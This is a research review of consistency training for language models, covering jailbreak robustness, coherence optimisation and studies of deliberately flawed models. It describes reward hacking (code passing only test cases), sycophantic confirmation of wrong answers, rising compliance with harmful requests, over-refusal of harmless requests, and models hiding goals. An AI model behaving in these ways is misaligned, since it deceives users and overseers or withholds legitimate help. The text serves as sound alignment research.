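The jailbreak result is a fairly good case of clarification, at least in the model's behaviour. Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but fulfilled when someone used a jailbreak. It is reasonable to treat the direct answer as the better guide to the model's disposition, because nobody was trying to manipulate it. But the training also made the model refuse many harmless requests that it used to answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method assumes a model behaves well on clean prompts, and could make it consistently unsafe if it doesn't.

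Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the approach to four other problems, including the distressed-sounding answers some models produce after a user repeatedly rejects their work. Training on clean answers helped with all four. But three methods that match the model's internal activity, instead of its answers, made the distressed-sounding answers more common. So the effect of the training depends on what the developer chooses to keep consistent, even when the aim is the same.

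### When the model already has a flaw

Africa and Mani asked what happens if the model's own answers are bad. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 deliberately flawed ones, each with one of four flaws:

- Reward hacking: exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: behaving badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
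- Spurious correlation: relying on a misleading cue, in this case treating any restaurant review that mentions ambiance as positive.
- Sycophancy: in this case, confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

They then applied seven consistency methods, the two above and five others. Diverse decoding generates answers in three different ways and has a separate model pick the best. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In self-refinement, the model revises its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it scores its answer. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the model's internal activity on clean and wrapped prompts.

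The table covers models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of runs in which the flaw became less common, followed by the average change in percentage points.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
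| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| Activation consistency | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Bias-augmented | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |

Across all methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63 per cent of runs, emergent misalignment in 72 per cent and spurious correlation in 50 per cent. Sycophancy fell in only 25 per cent.

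The last two rows show the largest improvements, but some of these models may have stopped cheating because they had lost most of their abilities. After training, they scored 28 and 26 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52 per cent.

Both methods also made sycophancy worse on average, although Irpan and colleagues had used them to reduce it. Africa and Mani's explanation is that their models were already sycophantic, so the clean answers were often sycophantic too. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt they give as an example only asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion to agree with.

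The effect of consistency training also depends on the model's earlier training. Averaged over the five methods that generate new training answers, sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

### Why do some flaws grow?

Africa and Mani study methods that pick the highest-scoring of several answers. They prove that if the probability of an answer showing the flaw never falls as its score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to show the flaw as a single random answer, and adding candidates never makes the flaw less likely. If that probability never rises with the score, the selected answer is at most as likely to show the flaw as a random one, and adding candidates never makes the flaw more likely.

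For example, suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and the program selects one of three answers, picking a confident one whenever there is one. Flattery appears in 80 per cent of the confident answers and 40 per cent of the others, so a single answer is flattering 60 per cent of the time. There is a 7/8 chance that at least one of the three answers is confident, so the selected answer is flattering 75 per cent of the time. If flattery instead appears in 40 per cent of the confident answers and 80 per cent of the others, a single answer is still flattering 60 per cent of the time, but the selected answer is flattering only 45 per cent of the time. Unlike a majority vote, this method doesn't necessarily favour the more common kind of answer.

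In the experiments, however, high-scoring answers were usually about as likely to be flawed as low-scoring ones. Selecting high-scoring answers should therefore have had little effect on the flaws, but the flaws often changed a lot. When Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates in a test on reward hacking, two of the three methods worked best with a single candidate, when no selection is possible.

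Africa and Mani therefore tried training without any scoring or selection. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and they trained it on all these answers. Reward hacking fell in 70 per cent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 per cent, as often as with many of the consistency methods. Sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, whereas it had risen by an average of 4.1 across the five methods that generate new training answers. They conclude that training on self-generated answers causes much of the reduction in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, while selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy.

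The first conclusion doesn't explain everything, because diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 29 points more than this simple training did on the same models. Always choosing the most probable word is also a form of selection, and for a one-word answer it works like a majority vote with a huge number of voters. The second conclusion rests on weaker evidence, since only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the simple training did. But sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs when a separate reward model scored answers for quality and picked which ones to train on, as developers commonly have reward models do.

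Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens flaws that vary in form and reinforces those that look alike each time. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, so by this explanation training should reduce reward hacking. Yet in ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never fell and rose by an average of 23 points, though emergent misalignment fell in all ten. This may be because larger models exploit loopholes more systematically. Ten runs are few, but they suggest that developers can't assume a method that removes a flaw from a small model will also remove it from a large one.

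### Does coherence lead to the truth?

There is also a theoretical case for making a model agree with itself. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a formal version for language models. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

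χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where P is the probability that a chosen model, the prior, gives each answer after seeing the earlier ones. A set is coherent if its answers are easy to predict from one another. To find such a set, the model repeatedly returns to one question and answers it again in light of all its other current answers. Qiu and colleagues show that a debate between two copies of a model works in this way.

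In one test, a small model's accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 25 to 36 per cent, although it was given no correct answers. Its accuracy on problems outside the set rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

The theory connects coherence to accuracy as follows. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's accuracy on these differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

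√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

Coherence (χ) is never positive, and the bound is tighter when χ is closer to zero. With 1,000 known answers and δ at 5 per cent, a set of answers with a coherence of −100 could be up to 32 percentage points less accurate overall than on the known questions. With a coherence of −10, the limit is 11 points. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a related guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a model trained on vast amounts of text is the best available approximation of that process.

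This argument makes several assumptions:

- The order in which the model sees its answers doesn't affect their joint probability. This is only roughly true of real models.
- The prior already resembles the process that generates the correct answers.
- The complete set of true answers is more coherent than a typical set from the prior, although the truth needn't be the likeliest answer to each question.

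Qiu and colleagues say that if the last assumption fails, the procedure may settle on coherent but false answers. They also point out that their theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy in bad cases, so it doesn't show that their method beats others in practice.

### Is there a truth about values to converge on?

For factual questions, the last assumption is plausible because true answers are consistent with each other, while a mistake is likely to contradict something the model gets right elsewhere. It is less clear what would make the assumption plausible for values. Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with a choice of sauces, and their simplest case uses these probabilities.

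| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Another sauce on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketchup on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Another sauce on fries | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent choice because it is the most probable pair. A model whose choices followed these probabilities would have mayonnaise on burgers 30 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three votes on whether to have it would reduce that to 21.6 per cent, while maximising coherence would raise it to 100 per cent. Both procedures would make the model more consistent, but they would change the same preference in opposite directions.

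The most coherent choice also depends on how we list the options. If we list only "mayonnaise" and "no mayonnaise" for each food, "no mayonnaise" on both has a probability of 70 per cent and becomes the most coherent choice. In a maths problem, the correct answer stays correct however we group the wrong ones, but no sauce is correct, so we can't use correctness to choose between lists.

Qiu and colleagues use a moral example as part of their answer to the worry that beliefs can be coherent but false. They argue that people came to recognise that slavery was wrong because it was inconsistent with the idea of universal human rights. But a slaveholder could also have removed the inconsistency by denying that human rights are universal. We reject that solution because we think it is morally wrong, not because it is less consistent.

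They also suggest choosing a prior that already has good values, so that deception and other bad behaviour would be hard to predict from its other answers. This may well work, but the values then come from the prior, and the search for coherence only spreads them, along with any flaws. For example, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that makes many answers easy to predict, so consistent flattery could score as highly coherent under a sycophantic prior. This would fit Africa and Mani's results, although they didn't measure coherence in this sense.

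In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones in light of its other answers. After 2,048 rounds, it answered the scientific questions in the style of the emotional ones, even though there were fewer emotional questions. An answer about photosynthesis spoke of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup in which this effect was clearest. The experiment measured style, but it shows that the more common pattern doesn't always prevail.

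We could instead define a correct answer about a model's values as one that matches what the model already values. The theory would then apply if the model's answers were already close to its real values and those values were more coherent than a typical set of its answers. But this assumes much of what we wanted to find out, and current models' preferences vary with context in ways that make the assumption doubtful.

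### Behaviour and values

The experiments measured the models' behaviour, such as whether they confirmed a wrong divisor or fulfilled a harmful request. These measurements are enough to show that consistency training can change behaviour in ways nobody chose. In Africa and Mani's experiments, for example, a score for compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113, although none of the training was meant to increase it.

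It is harder to say whether the models' values changed, because the rate at which a model agrees with users doesn't show why it agrees. Africa and Mani made their models sycophantic with about 20 examples in which the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it. A model that then confirms wrong answers may care about pleasing the user, or it may just have learned that this kind of conversation ends in agreement.

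It is also unclear whether to compare the result with the model's original values or its flawed ones, because the researchers had only recently added the flaws. If consistency training removes a model's reward hacking, it may be restoring how the model tended to behave before. That would clarify the original model's values but change the flawed model's. A flaw that had developed throughout a model's training might respond differently. Africa and Mani didn't test models that hide their goals, though they expect such deception to be a coherent flaw, the kind that consistency training tends to reinforce.

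Researchers could learn more by training copies of the same model with different consistency methods, or on the same prompts in a different order, and comparing the copies' choices in situations the training didn't cover. If the copies agreed, the training would be more likely to have uncovered something the model already valued. If one copy always chose mayonnaise and another never did, at least one would have got its consistent preference from the training.
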